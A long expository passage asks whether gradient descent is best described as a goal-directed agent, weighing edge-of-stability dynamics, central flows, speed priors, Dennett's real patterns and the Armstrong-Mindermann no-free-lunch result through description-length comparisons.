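Real networks usually train at learning rates where this problem arises. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks with full-batch gradient descent and tracked the sharpness, the curvature of the loss in its most curved direction. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent diverges if the sharpness exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate, as it does in the one-parameter example with η = 2.5.

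In their experiments, the sharpness tended to rise during training, for reasons they could not explain. Once it reached 2/η, it stayed at or just above that value, a regime they call the edge of stability. One of their networks had two hidden layers of 200 units and learned to classify 5,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. At a learning rate of 0.01, the threshold was 200. After the sharpness crossed it, the weights began to swing back and forth along the most curved direction, and the swings grew until the loss spiked about 215 steps later. But training didn't diverge. The loss rose and fell over short stretches but kept falling over the long run.

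The same pattern appeared in eleven networks on that task, each with two kinds of loss, in a Transformer trained on text, and in three standard image networks trained on all of CIFAR-10. In one of the image networks, a VGG, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 along the gradient flow. Gradient descent would need a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps to stay below the threshold throughout. At a learning rate of 0.16, the network finished training in 329 steps.

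Engineers therefore have a strong reason to avoid runs in which every step lowers the loss. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues also tested a rule that resets the learning rate to 1/sharpness at each step, which makes the loss fall at every step. A fixed learning rate did much better, even though it often raised the loss.

This weakens the agent description "each step lowers the loss". If the loss rose on 3 steps in 10 (an invented figure), listing the exceptions in a run of 1,000 steps would take about 880 bits, not many fewer than the 1,000 needed to record every rise and fall directly. The exact one-step objective still predicts every step, but only because it restates the update rule.

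Cohen, Kaur and colleagues write that gradient descent at the edge of stability is "trying" to increase the sharpness (their quotation marks). When they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run, the sharpness immediately began to rise towards the new threshold. Nothing in the update rule favours high sharpness, although someone who looked only at this behaviour might conclude that it was the goal. On a quadratic loss the sharpness never changes, so the tendency comes from the losses of neural networks.

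### Why training doesn't diverge

A loss with two parameters, x and s, shows how the oscillations limit themselves:

L(x, s) = sx²/2 − cs

Here c is a small positive constant. The curvature in the x direction is s, so s plays the part of the sharpness. The updates are

x ← (1 − ηs)x

s ← s + η(c − x²/2)

While x is close to zero, the curvature s rises by about ηc at each step. Once s exceeds 2/η, x oscillates, changing sign at every step and growing in magnitude. When x² exceeds 2c, the oscillation starts to reduce s, and once s is below 2/η, the oscillation shrinks again.

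Expanding the gradient to one more term than usual shows that real losses have the same feedback. Damian and others published this analysis earlier, and *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) builds on it. If the weights are displaced by x along the most curved direction, the gradient contains the extra term ½x²∇S, where S is the sharpness. Each update therefore includes a small step of gradient descent on the sharpness, and larger swings make that step larger.

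### The smoothed path

The individual swings are hard to predict, but Cohen, Damian and colleagues found that their average effect is not. They average the steps over a short window and obtain an equation for the smoothed path, which they call a central flow. With one unit of time per step and one direction at the edge of stability, it is

θ̇ = −η[∇L(θ) + ½σ²∇S(θ)]

The quantity σ² is the average squared size of the swings. Only one value keeps the sharpness at exactly 2/η:

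σ² = 2⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ / ‖∇S‖²

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which here measures how strongly descending the loss would raise the sharpness. In the two-parameter example, the central flow holds s at 2/η and gives σ² = 2c, the value at which the upward and downward pushes on s cancel.

The same equation can be read as a goal of lowering L as fast as possible without letting the sharpness exceed 2/η. Cohen, Damian and colleagues prove that the loss never rises along this path. The actual weights have a higher loss because they oscillate between the sides of a valley, while the smoothed path runs near its floor. The average gap is about 1/η times the total variance of the oscillations, so the flow also predicts the smoothed training curve.

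Tests of the central flow covered six architectures. A convolutional network, a ResNet and a Vision Transformer classified images from a subset of CIFAR-10, and an LSTM, a Transformer and a Mamba model learned a synthetic sorting task. In the Vision Transformer run, the sharpness reached the threshold around step 2,900, and the curvature along a second direction reached it around step 3,600. Gradient descent stayed close to the central flow but moved far from ordinary gradient flow. The central flow also predicted the variance of the swings in each direction. Barrett and Dherin's correction helped only slightly before the edge of stability and failed once training reached it.

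The fit gets worse at larger learning rates, after very large spikes in training, and in networks with non-smooth parts such as ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. It also tends to be worse for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, than for squared error. Computing the flow takes a lot of computation, so all the tests used small networks, and they covered only full-batch training.

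Later work fills some of the gaps. The original derivation of the central flow was informal. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives it as a formal limit of gradient descent, assuming that the loss has a sharp valley. *Edge Flow* (2026) adds a separate equation for the size of the swings, which lets their size lag behind the sharpness. This lag reproduces the overshoot that occurs when training first reaches the threshold, which the central flow leaves out. On a convolutional network, both flows matched the training loss well, but their weights stayed closer to each other than to those of gradient descent. Agreement between two models of training is therefore weak evidence that either follows the exact path of gradient descent.

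Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, derive the central flow and a related model from a single function of two consecutive positions, which they credit to Litman. Let m be the midpoint of the two positions and δ half the displacement between them. Then

Ψ(m, δ) = ½[L(m + δ) + L(m − δ)] − ‖δ‖²/η

The related model, rod flow, descends Ψ in the midpoint m and climbs it in the swing δ. For the loss θ²/2, Ψ is m²/2 + (1/2 − 1/η)δ². At learning rates of 0.1 and 1.5, the coefficient of δ² is negative, so climbing Ψ makes the swings shrink. At 2.5, the coefficient is positive and the swings grow, as in the actual runs. But using Ψ as a goal would require two agents with opposite aims, one choosing the midpoint to make Ψ small and the other choosing the swing to make it large.

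### Mini-batch noise

Most training uses stochastic gradient descent, which computes each gradient from a small random sample of the data called a mini-batch. For finite steps, *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) and *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) extend Barrett and Dherin's analysis to this setting. In the 2023 version, the modified loss uses only the current mini-batch X_t:

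L(θ; X_t) + (η/4)‖∇L(θ; X_t)‖²

This fits each step closely, but the goal changes whenever the mini-batch does.

Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles for deep networks*, looked for one function that describes the long run. They model the mini-batches as continuous random noise and assume that the weights eventually settle into a stable distribution. That distribution minimizes

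average of Φ − (η/2b) × entropy

where b is the batch size and the entropy measures how spread out the weights are. The function Φ, called a potential, is low where the weights spend most of their time. They prove that Φ equals the loss only if the noise is equally strong in every direction.

For example, the loss L = (θ₁² + θ₂²)/2 has the same curvature in both directions. But if the noise has variance 1 along θ₁ and 0.01 along θ₂, the potential is θ₁²/2 + 50θ₂², which has a hundred times as much curvature along θ₂ as along θ₁. The weights then vary as they would under uniform noise if that potential were the loss.

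In the networks that Chaudhari and Soatto measured, the noise was concentrated in 0.3% to 2% of the possible directions. Their theory predicts that such uneven noise can make the weights circulate in closed loops instead of jittering around a minimum. In one example they construct, the process circles a saddle point, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others.

To look for loops, Chaudhari and Soatto trained a small network on shrunken images of handwritten digits for 100,000 passes through the data. The weights' movements contained slow periodic components, and the weights stayed correlated over long intervals. The full gradient also remained large, which would be surprising if the weights had settled near a minimum. These results fit the prediction, but slow drift along nearly flat directions might produce similar correlations. The theory also assumes that part of the motion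 has no net inflow or outflow anywhere, and it treats training as continuous and already in a steady state. Chaudhari and Soatto acknowledge that real training takes discrete steps and makes only a few passes through the data.

Even if the theory is right, Φ does not fully describe a run. It predicts where the weights are likely to be, but not the order in which they visit those places. The looping motion leaves the minimized quantity unchanged, so an agent description based on Φ needs extra bits to specify that motion.

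### What Adam changes

Adam adds momentum to gradient descent, which carries over part of earlier steps, and gives each weight its own step size, based on a running average of its squared gradients. Adam without momentum is called RMSProp. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) derives finite-step corrections for both optimizers, and Regis and Chewi derive central flows for Adam and AdamW, a common variant.

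Cohen, Damian and colleagues explain the effect most clearly for a simplified RMSProp that has one step size for all weights. At the edge of stability, its average step size is 2/S, the largest stable value at the current position. The learning rate that the programmer sets then controls how strongly the smoothed path avoids sharp regions, and no longer directly determines the step size. The smoothed path lowers the loss more slowly at first than a version without this sharpness penalty, but faster later, because it reaches flatter regions that allow larger steps.

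The same feedback between swings and curvature, together with a running average of past gradients, makes progress slower at first and faster later. An observer could easily mistake this trade-off for foresight, but the update rule does not take future progress into account.

### What a better goal is worth

In all these cases, "it minimizes L" is too simple a goal to predict the path, so the agent description must add a term to L, impose a constraint or replace L with another function. Each new function can be computed from the original loss, the training data and a few settings, all of which the update rule also uses. The loss and the data therefore still cancel when the lengths of the two descriptions are compared, and a better goal adds only some formulas and the routines that evaluate them.

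The update rule needs no such revision, but for stochastic gradient descent it must be given the examples in each mini-batch. With 50,000 images in batches of 100, listing them takes about 446,000 bits for each pass through the data. But the batches come from a pseudorandom generator, and a 64-bit seed reproduces the order for the whole run. Given the seed and arithmetic that always rounds the same way, the rule predicts every step exactly. An agent description can use the seed too, so this doesn't change the margin. But noise doesn't justify using a goal that predicts only averages, because the steps are random only to someone who lacks the seed.

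Recovering individual steps from the central flow, for example, takes many extra bits, because the flow gives the variance of the swings but not their exact values. Suppose a typical swing is 100 times the precision at which the swings are recorded. A code that uses only the variance and treats each swing as independent needs about 8.7 bits per step for each oscillating direction. With three such directions, that is roughly 26,000 extra bits over 1,000 steps, while the update rule needs none.

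The agent description has a much better chance if the record contains only the smoothed path. "Lower L without letting the sharpness exceed 2/η" may then be the shortest summary. In the invented language, with added symbols for flow and sharpness, it takes eight symbols, or 48 bits. The rival device description consists of running the update rule and averaging the results. Repeating the rule took 60 bits before, and averaging adds one symbol for the operation and one for the window length. The total is 72 bits, 24 more than the agent description.

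However, that margin depends on the language already having those two symbols. Without them, the description would have to spell out how to find the sharpness and how to enforce the limit when several directions reach it at once, which would take far more than 24 bits. The central flow also only approximates the smoothed path, while averaging the actual steps gives it exactly at any level of detail. The agent description therefore keeps its advantage only if the record is coarse enough to hide the errors.

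The constrained goal can also be written as a mechanical rule, which is to move along −∇L after removing the part that would push the sharpness above 2/η. With suitable symbols, this rule is about as short as the goal. So even for the smoothed path, where the original update rule is the longer description, an agent description may be little or no shorter than a device description of the flow.

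## Does counting computing time change the answer?

The description lengths so far ignore how long a program takes to run, which may put the agent description at a disadvantage. The update rule is short, but using it to find out where a training run ends requires applying it at every step. Before the run starts, anyone can predict from the goal that the loss will end low. If computing time counts too, the agent description's speed might make up for its extra length. The calculations below for gradient descent and a chess network are original, and their operation counts are round figures chosen for illustration.

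### A prior that penalizes slow programs

A speed prior penalizes a hypothesis for its computing time as well as its length. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, derives one from the postulate that all the outputs no method can compute within time t should have a combined prior probability at most proportional to 1/t. The resulting measure of simplicity is based on the fastest way of describing something instead of the shortest.

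Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, propose a variant that is easy to convert into bits. It adds up a contribution from every program p that prints the data x:

S(x) = Σ_p 2^(−length(p)) / t(p, x)

Here t(p, x) is the time p takes. Each program counts as if it had length(p) + log₂ t(p, x) bits, so doubling the running time has the same effect as adding one bit of code. A thousand operations add about 10 bits, and 10²⁵ operations, roughly the scale of a large language model's training, add only about 83. Filan and colleagues also show that Schmidhuber's original prior is the same sum, up to a constant factor, with the length doubled to give 2 × length(p) + log₂ t(p, x).

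If the record contains every step, counting computing time barely changes the margin. Both descriptions have to compute the gradient, and the agent description then also has to search for the best step. With a batch of a million words, computing the gradient takes millions of operations per parameter. Even an inefficient search that tries a thousand values for each parameter would therefore lengthen the run by less than 1%, or about a hundredth of a bit.

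Describing gradient descent as a more far-sighted agent does worse. If the agent replans the whole remaining run before every step, the program's running time grows with the square of the number of steps, which adds about 20 bits by the millionth step. Filan and colleagues prove that when one program's running time grows faster than another's, the slower program's relative contribution to their prior shrinks towards zero as the record gets longer.

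### Planning for free

Orseau and colleagues suggest using a speed prior for the device mixture, so that the bits counted for a device program with a built-in planner include the planner's running time as well as the program's length.

But they see a problem with this. The Bellman equation gives the value of an action in terms of the values of the situations it leads to, and solving it reveals the best action. Their agent descriptions can use this equation without a penalty for the time needed to solve it. If running time counts against devices but not against agents, everything may look like an agent. As a possible correction, they suggest doubling the penalty on the utility function from ℓ(u) bits to 2ℓ(u), where ℓ(u) is its length.

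The grid experiments by Orseau and colleagues don't test this correction, since they use simple tables for the devices and equal weights for the four goals. The method has to solve a planning problem for each goal before it can score any moves. Their stated running time leaves this step out, though the omission hardly matters on a small grid.

In gradient descent, the agent description would mostly leave the gradient uncounted, and computing the gradient is nearly all of the work. Suppose both descriptions can call the loss function and a run takes 10²⁵ operations. In the invented language, the device description is 36 bits long and the agent description is 48 bits long without its optimizer.

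| Counted for the device | Counted for the agent | Device (bits) | Agent (bits) | Margin (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Length | 36 | 48 | −12 |
| Length and time | Length | 119 | 48 | +71 |
| Length and time | Twice the length | 119 | 96 | +23 |
| Twice the length, and time | Twice the length | 155 | 96 | +59 |
| Length and time | Length and time | 119 | 131 | −12 |

With the doubled penalty, the agent description still wins by 23 bits. But in the 25-step example, where time adds only about 5 bits, it loses by 55. The two descriptions tie at about 10¹⁸ operations, so the result would depend on the run's length, even though the procedure does the same thing at every step. Using Schmidhuber's prior for the devices doubles their length as well, and the correction no longer offsets the bits added for time.

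The correction goes too far if both descriptions contain the loss. It then doubles the 8 billion bits of training data in the utility function, which favors the device description by about 8 billion bits. Counting computing time for both descriptions is fairer, because finding the best step requires computing the gradient. The margin then returns to its original −12 bits.

### Predictions that skip the run

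Predicting from a goal saves more computing time if the record contains only the result and not the steps. How much it saves depends on how precise the prediction has to be.

Predicting the exact final weights from "it minimizes L" requires solving the minimization, usually by running gradient descent or a related method. An exhaustive search that tries 100 values for each of 1,000 parameters would need 100^1000 evaluations. That adds 6,644 bits, as many as it takes to write down the weights at that precision. Even a perfect solver would give the wrong weights whenever training settles in a local minimum with higher loss than the global minimum.

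Only coarse predictions take little computing time. Suppose we again use the loss θ²/2, start at θ = 10, and run gradient descent for 100 steps at each of 40 learning rates (0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 4.0), recording only whether the final loss is below 0.01. The final loss is below 0.01 for the 19 learning rates below 2 and for none of the others. The time column counts one operation for each answer or update, and the data column allows for an unknown error rate.

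| Description | Length (bits) | Time (bits) | Data (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The loss ends low" | 6 | 5.3 | 42.3 | 53.6 |
| Apply the update rule, then check the loss | 78 | 12.0 | 5.4 | 95.4 |
| "The loss ends low if η is below 2" | 18 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 28.7 |

The blanket prediction beats the update rule here, although it is wrong about more than half of the runs. It wins mostly because it is so short; the time it saves is worth only 7 bits. The lead disappears by 100 runs, because each new run adds about one bit to the blanket prediction's total and almost nothing to the update rule's.

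The stability limit is the best description in the table. It is as quick to apply as the blanket prediction, is right every time, and doesn't refer to a goal. If all 40 runs had succeeded, the best description would have been a program that always outputs "yes", which doesn't refer to a goal either.

Mechanical shortcuts can also give more precise predictions than the goal does. In the run at a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies the loss by 0.81. Someone who has seen only the first two readings, 50 and 40.5, can calculate without tracking the parameter that the loss will be 0.26 after 25 steps.

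Coarse predictions can still carry a lot of information. Suppose a network learns to recognize digits from 1,000 labelled pictures, and the record contains its final answers for those pictures. Encoding the answers by blind guessing would take 3,322 bits. Given the labels, we can predict nearly all the answers immediately from "training will fit the data", whereas with the update rule we have to compute the whole training run. This is probably the best case for the agent description, but "the answers match the labels" is just as fast and doesn't involve a goal.

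### What a perfect physicist would miss

Dennett argues that goals describe something real even for a predictor who doesn't need shortcuts. *True Believers* considers an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose Martians could predict everything people do from the movements of subatomic particles, without treating anyone as having beliefs or desires. People would then seem to have beliefs only from the viewpoint of less intelligent observers.

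Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something objective. They could predict the exact finger movements of a stockbroker who phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. But they would miss a real pattern if they didn't see that countless other movements, by countless other people, would have had the same effect on the market.

*Real Patterns* has an example closer to gradient descent. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are on or off, and a single short rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its eight neighbours. Like gradient descent's update rule, it is easy to state but has to be applied over and over. One could in principle build a huge configuration of cells that plays chess. Dennett contrasts working out White's best move in one's head with updating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand generations. Three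 trillion cells and 300,000 generations would take about 10¹⁸ updates. A speed prior adds only 60 bits for them, which greatly understates how much a person gains by thinking about the chess instead, since no one could ever carry out that many updates.

Part of this argument carries over to gradient descent. Changing the random seed or the order of the data may change every final weight, but the loss will usually still end low. A Martian who computed one run perfectly and didn't notice this would also be missing a real pattern. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a more strongly realist criterion than Dennett's. Under this criterion, if a system instantiates a pattern well, a short program can compute our interpretation of the system. The falling loss seems to do well by this standard too, because the program that computes the loss from the weights is L itself, which both descriptions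 already use.

A real pattern need not involve a goal. *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond* (Wallace, 2024) applies Dennett's idea to a sealed box of fluid. Fully describing its roughly 10²⁴ atoms takes 6 × 10²⁴ numbers, while fluid dynamics needs only several smooth functions, such as density and pressure. The fluid is therefore a real pattern, but it isn't an agent. Ladyman's *Patterns All The Way Up* gives the example of Boyle's law, under which a gas's pressure is inversely proportional to its volume at a fixed temperature. The law holds for any gas, but only approximately and only if the volume changes slowly. "Training lowers the loss" is a similar generalization. It holds for many networks, with exceptions, if the learning rate isn't too high.

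The chess player differs from the gas because an observer who knows the player's goal can work out particular moves in a position nobody has seen before. Dennett estimates that knowing the goal usually rules out about 90% of the legal moves. Knowing that training is supposed to lower the loss doesn't help an observer work out particular weights in the same way.

Dennett also rejects attributing beliefs and goals to a thing when doing so gives us no predictive power that we didn't already have. His example is a lectern, which one could describe as wanting to stay at the centre of the civilized world and believing that it is already there. Gradient descent is a somewhat better candidate than the lectern, since "the loss will fall" can be informative about a network that nobody has trained yet. But people mostly expect the loss to fall because of earlier runs and what they know about learning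 rates, and they could make the same prediction without attributing a goal to gradient descent.

### The network that training produces

The trained network is a much better candidate for agency than the procedure that trained it. Take the earlier example of a chess network with a billion bytes of weights, or 8 billion bits. Suppose the rules of chess and the goal of winning take 10,000 bits to describe, and each position has 40 legal moves. If the goal narrows these down to four, in line with Dennett's estimate, specifying the network's actual move takes 2 bits instead of 5.3. A list of the weights is far longer than the description of the rules and goal, but it lets us predict every move exactly.

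A third description, "run this training recipe on this data, then use the resulting network", could beat the agent description. It is a device description that also predicts every move exactly. For the chess network, it takes only 400,000 bits of code and no data, because the network learns through self-play.

| Description | Bits for 100,000 moves | Bits for 1 million moves |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and goal | 210,000 | 2.01 million |
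| List of weights | 8 billion | 8 billion |
| Training recipe | 400,000 | 400,000 |

The agent description beats the list of weights by nearly 8 billion bits, a far larger margin than gradient descent had in any fair comparison. But the training recipe overtakes the agent description after 195,000 moves, and its lead keeps growing. The recipe would also predict the network's moves in strange positions, where the goal may be a poor guide. *Grokking the intentional stance* makes the related point that a model of any AI system's goals holds up in new situations only with further assumptions about how the system works inside.

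The recipe can also be longer than the list of weights. A network with a billion 16-bit weights takes 16 billion bits to list. If it learned from 100 gigabytes of text, the recipe has to include 800 billion bits of data. Even if the text compresses to a tenth of its size, the recipe is five times as long as the list of weights. For such a network, the recipe is the shorter device description only if both sides already have the data, so that the recipe can omit it.

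For the chess network, an ordinary speed prior doesn't weaken the recipe much. If training takes 10²⁰ operations, the prior adds 66 bits to the recipe's 400,000. Kosoy's measure with computing time included can weaken the recipe more, because it doesn't fix the penalty for each doubling of time. It counts the time taken to build a policy separately from the time taken to run it. For the agent description to regain its lead at a million moves, the penalty would have to be about 24,000 bits for each doubling of the training time. The agent description should also include its own planning time. If finding the four plausible moves takes 10⁹ operations per position, and planning carries the same penalty as training, the required penalty rises to about 97,000 bits per doubling.

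Kosoy's g is less strict because it doesn't require the goal to predict exact moves. As before, a short program that searches every line of play keeps g small if computing time isn't counted. Adding 1 bit for each doubling of computing time changes little, since even a search of 10¹²⁰ steps, which no computer could finish, adds only 399 bits.

If each doubling of computing time adds 10,000 bits, the same search adds about 4 million bits, and the training recipe becomes the policy with the lower total, at about 1.06 million. Subtracting the goal's 10,000 bits means that g for the chess network could be as high as 1.05 million, ignoring the bits added for memory. Adding more bits per doubling raises the recipe's total and therefore the maximum possible g.

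Gradient descent gains far less when each doubling of computing time counts as many bits. Computing a gradient takes at most about five times as long as computing the loss, or 2.3 doublings. For the goal of a low loss, counting each doubling as 10,000 bits adds at most 23,000 bits to the earlier bound on g, because each step takes little more work than checking how well the goal is met. If the gradient arrives as an input, the procedure only has to multiply it by −η, and even this addition disappears.

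The figures for both systems are upper limits. The limit for gradient descent is low, which rules out a large g for this goal. The chess network's high limit doesn't settle whether its g is large, because some undiscovered program may play as well after much less computation, and nobody knows how to prove that no such program exists.

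## If the agent description wins, is a low loss the goal?

Orseau and colleagues' posterior for "agent" adds up the weight of every goal in the agent mixture, so it can be high even when no goal is more probable than the others. One of the earlier records had 25 downward moves, three possible actions and four targets that all lay in the direction of travel. The posterior for "agent" was 0.93, and because the four targets predicted the moves equally well, each received a quarter of that, or about 0.23.

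Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a preference for short descriptions can't break ties of this kind. Their argument is about people, and the applications to gradient descent below are this report's own, as are the bit counts and worked numbers, unless a source is named.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

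Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer what people want from what they do. Since people make systematic mistakes, Armstrong and Mindermann explain a policy π by two hidden parts: a reward function R, which scores the possible actions in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. All of a person's rationality and biases belong to the planner. A pair fits the behaviour if

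p(R) = π

They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so further observation can't help. Their no-free-lunch theorem has two parts:

- For every policy π and every reward R, some planner p gives p(R) = π.
- For every planner p and every policy π that p can produce, some reward R gives p(R) = π.

The first part holds because a planner can ignore the reward and always output π, so any reward function fits any behaviour. As a result, whatever someone does to help the person, the outcome is at least half as bad as the worst possible one under some reward function that fits the evidence.

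Preferring the shortest pair doesn't solve the problem, because three degenerate pairs are always among the shortest. One combines the planner that ignores its input with a reward of zero everywhere. Another combines a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a contrived reward for doing exactly what π does. The last reverses both parts of the greedy pair, so its reward penalizes doing what π does and its planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. These pairs are short because they can be built from the shortest pair that fits. Applying that pair's planner to its reward gives π, and a few more symbols turn π into any of the three. If a language can express these operations in c bits, each degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than the shortest pair. Reversing both parts of *any* pair also takes only a few bits, so simplicity can't distinguish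 a person's reward function from its negative.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any pair people would accept as reasonable is much longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to record every bias. One bias is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for something. A reasonable pair would have to specify why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

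We can write the corresponding pairs for gradient descent in the invented language with 6-bit symbols. The box □ marks where the planner uses the reward, and both the planner and the reward can call L.

| What the pair attributes to gradient descent | Planner | Reward | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants low L and acts competently | × η grad □ θ | neg L | 36 |
| Wants high L and always errs | × η grad neg □ θ | L | 36 |
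| Wants nothing and follows the rule anyway | neg × η grad L θ | 0 | 42 |
| Wants to follow the update rule | argmax Δ □ | neg sq + Δ × η grad L θ | 66 |
| Wants to break the update rule and always errs | argmin Δ □ | sq + Δ × η grad L θ | 60 |

The first two rows contain the same six symbols, × η grad neg L θ, in the same order. They differ only in whether the minus sign belongs to the reward or to the planner.

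The conjecture about reasonable pairs fails here because gradient descent has no long list of biases to record and "wants low L" ties for the shortest description. But the table gives that goal little support. A constant of a few dozen bits is negligible for a human policy of millions of bits, but it is as large as the whole description of gradient descent. The five pairs lie within 30 bits of each other, so adding a symbol or two could change their order.

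Counting computing time doesn't separate them. Moving a minus sign takes no time, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that the degenerate pairs stay among the simplest under two measures that add running time to length. Their greedy planner runs the policy just once, because it recognizes a reward of this form and doesn't have to run the policy again for each possible action to see which one earns the reward.

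### Two replies, and a cheaper assumption

Kosoy's measure g rejects the contrived goals because it subtracts the length of the utility function. It also rejects "wants high L and always errs", because a system that always errs is easy to match. Leaving out the bits for the prior, which could only lower g, the invented language gives these limits:

| Goal | Length of the goal | A policy that does at least as well | Upper limit on g for this goal |
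|---|---|---|---|
| Low L | 12 | Jump to the minimum, 24 bits | 12 |
| High L | 6 | Stand still, 6 bits | 0 |
| Nothing | 6 | Stand still, 6 bits | 0 |
| Follow the update rule | 54 | Gradient descent, 36 bits | −18 |

"Low L" has the highest limit, but only by two symbols. Kosoy has conjectured that if a policy has a large enough g for each of two goals, then acting on one of them would also serve the other almost as well as possible. She thinks her formal statement of this is probably false but that a correct version may exist. A correct version would be a strong answer to Armstrong and Mindermann, whose result leaves a helper with no idea what to do, but it wouldn't apply to gradient descent with the gradient as an input, where g is small for every goal.

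A much simpler assumption, that an agent is right more often than wrong, removes the problem of the minus sign. Orseau and colleagues average over error rates from 0 to 1, which is why a goal and its opposite can tie when there are only two actions. If we allow only error rates below one half, "low L" becomes about 67 million times as probable as "high L" on the record of 25 downward moves. Armstrong and Mindermann would class this as a normative assumption, meaning a belief about what counts as roughly rational behaviour that no observation can supply, but it seems reasonable. It still doesn't rule out "wants to follow the update rule", because a system with that goal never errs.

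Another reply is that Occam's razor might be enough. Critics of the paper point out that a reasonable planner and reward could be complex without being more complex than the policy, because the shortest program for a person's behaviour may consist of that planner and reward. Similarly, the laws and initial conditions of physics contain information about events that never happened, which a list of actual events lacks, yet they may still be the shortest way to generate that list. The critics add that one can always insert two negations that cancel out into a good theory, so if such changes were a problem for Occam's razor, it would fail everywhere. With the razor, we can reject the altered theory because it is slightly longer.

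Armstrong replies that the policy doesn't determine which of a person's choices are mistakes, so a pair that identifies them must contain extra information. For people, the disagreement is about whether that information is already implicit in the shortest program for their behaviour, and neither side has a proof.

The critics are right that the shortest program for gradient descent already contains the sensible pair. But their answer to the problem of cancelling negations doesn't apply here. Gradient descent has a single minus sign, which must belong to either the planner or the reward, so the perverse reading needs no extra symbols. The razor can reject the longer pairs in the table, by margins that depend on the vocabulary, but it can't distinguish between the first two.

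### Other functions that the same steps descend

Even if we assume a competent planner, L isn't the only function that gradient descent could be lowering. If φ is an increasing function with a positive slope, then

∇φ(L) = φ′(L)∇L

so φ(L) has the same downhill directions as L. In the one-parameter example at θ = 10, the loss is 50 and its slope is 10, while the slope of L² is 1,000. A learning rate of 0.001 for L² gives the same step of 1 as a learning rate of 0.1 for L. To keep matching, the rate for L² has to change at every step, so the description of exact steps is shorter with L. Multiplying L by a constant and dividing η by the same constant changes nothing at all.

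L and L² might be called the same goal because they rank all parameter settings in the same order. They can favour different choices only when outcomes are uncertain. For example, a coin toss between losses of 0 and 9 has a lower average loss than a certain loss of 5, but a higher average squared loss (40.5 against 25). Plain gradient descent never chooses between gambles, so we can't tell from its behaviour which function it is averaging. This argument applies only to functions of the total loss. Squaring the loss of each training example separately gives more weight to examples with large losses, which generally changes the steps gradient descent takes.

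Changing how we measure distance allows goals that differ more. Whether a flow is the gradient of a function depends on the metric as well as the function (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Gradient dynamical system*). *The Optimiser Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) calls the choice of metric "somewhat arbitrary" from a geometric perspective, with a possible exception for natural gradient methods.

Take a loss with two parameters, L = (x² + y²)/2. Gradient descent moves each point straight towards the origin. Now take another function and another way of measuring a step (a, b):

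E = (x² + 4y²)/2, with squared step length a² + 4b²

The slopes of E are x and 4y. The new metric divides the second slope by 4, so steepest descent on E takes the same steps as gradient descent on L, at any learning rate. But the two functions rank some points differently. The point (2, 0) has a loss of 2 under both, while (0, 1.5) has a loss of 1.125 under L and 4.5 under E.

A compression test would normally select L here, because E needs a special metric and two extra 4s. That choice depends on the coordinates. If we write the second parameter as z = 2y, E becomes (x² + z²)/2 with ordinary distance, and L needs a special metric instead.

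### The Lyapunov result

Examples like this are easy to construct because of a general theorem, which Bárta, Chill and Fašangová prove in *Every ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system* (2012). A strict Lyapunov function is one that falls whenever the system moves. For a differential equation

u̇ + F(u) = 0

the theorem has two conditions. F must be continuous, and there must be a continuously differentiable function E with

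⟨E′(u), F(u)⟩ > 0 wherever F(u) ≠ 0

Then there is a metric, defined everywhere except at the rest points where F(u) = 0, under which F is the gradient of E. So if a system always lowers a function, it follows that function's steepest descent under this metric. The proof builds the metric point by point, making the direction of motion perpendicular to the surfaces on which E is constant, then adjusting the length of F to match the rate at which E falls.

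The theorem implies that gradient flow on a loss L can also be steepest descent on a function that ranks whole outcomes differently from L. In the two-valley loss from the discussion of planning, the loss is 0.48 at the bottom of one valley and −0.51 at the bottom of the other. We can define a function E by multiplying the slope in the θ₁ direction by four everywhere on the shallower valley's side of the ridge and leaving the rest of L unchanged. The slope in that direction is zero along the ridge line, so the two parts join smoothly enough for the theorem. Gradient flow on L always lowers E too, but the valley that was shallower in L reaches −1.16 in E, which makes it the deeper one. The same flow is therefore steepest descent on E, even though E's lowest point is in the other valley. This is possible because the flow depends only on the local slope, so the relative depths of the valleys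 don't affect it.

In *Every evolution equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system*, Bárta extends the theorem to many equations for quantities that vary over space. One example is the heat equation, with the temperature held at zero on the boundary. Heat flow lowers both the total squared temperature and the total squared temperature gradient, so we could describe lowering either one as its goal.

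Bárta also gives a two-dimensional example that shows the limits of the result:

ẋ = −y, ẏ = 2x − 2y

This describes a weight on a spring with friction, where x is the position and −y the velocity. It is also what gradient descent with momentum does on the loss x², in the limit of small steps and with a suitable amount of friction. A run that starts at rest at x = 1 overshoots the minimum and reaches −0.043 before turning back, so the loss x² rises for part of the way. A function that always falls is

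E = 2x² + y² − xy

which depends on the velocity as well as the parameter. So with momentum, the Lyapunov function isn't the loss that anyone wrote down.

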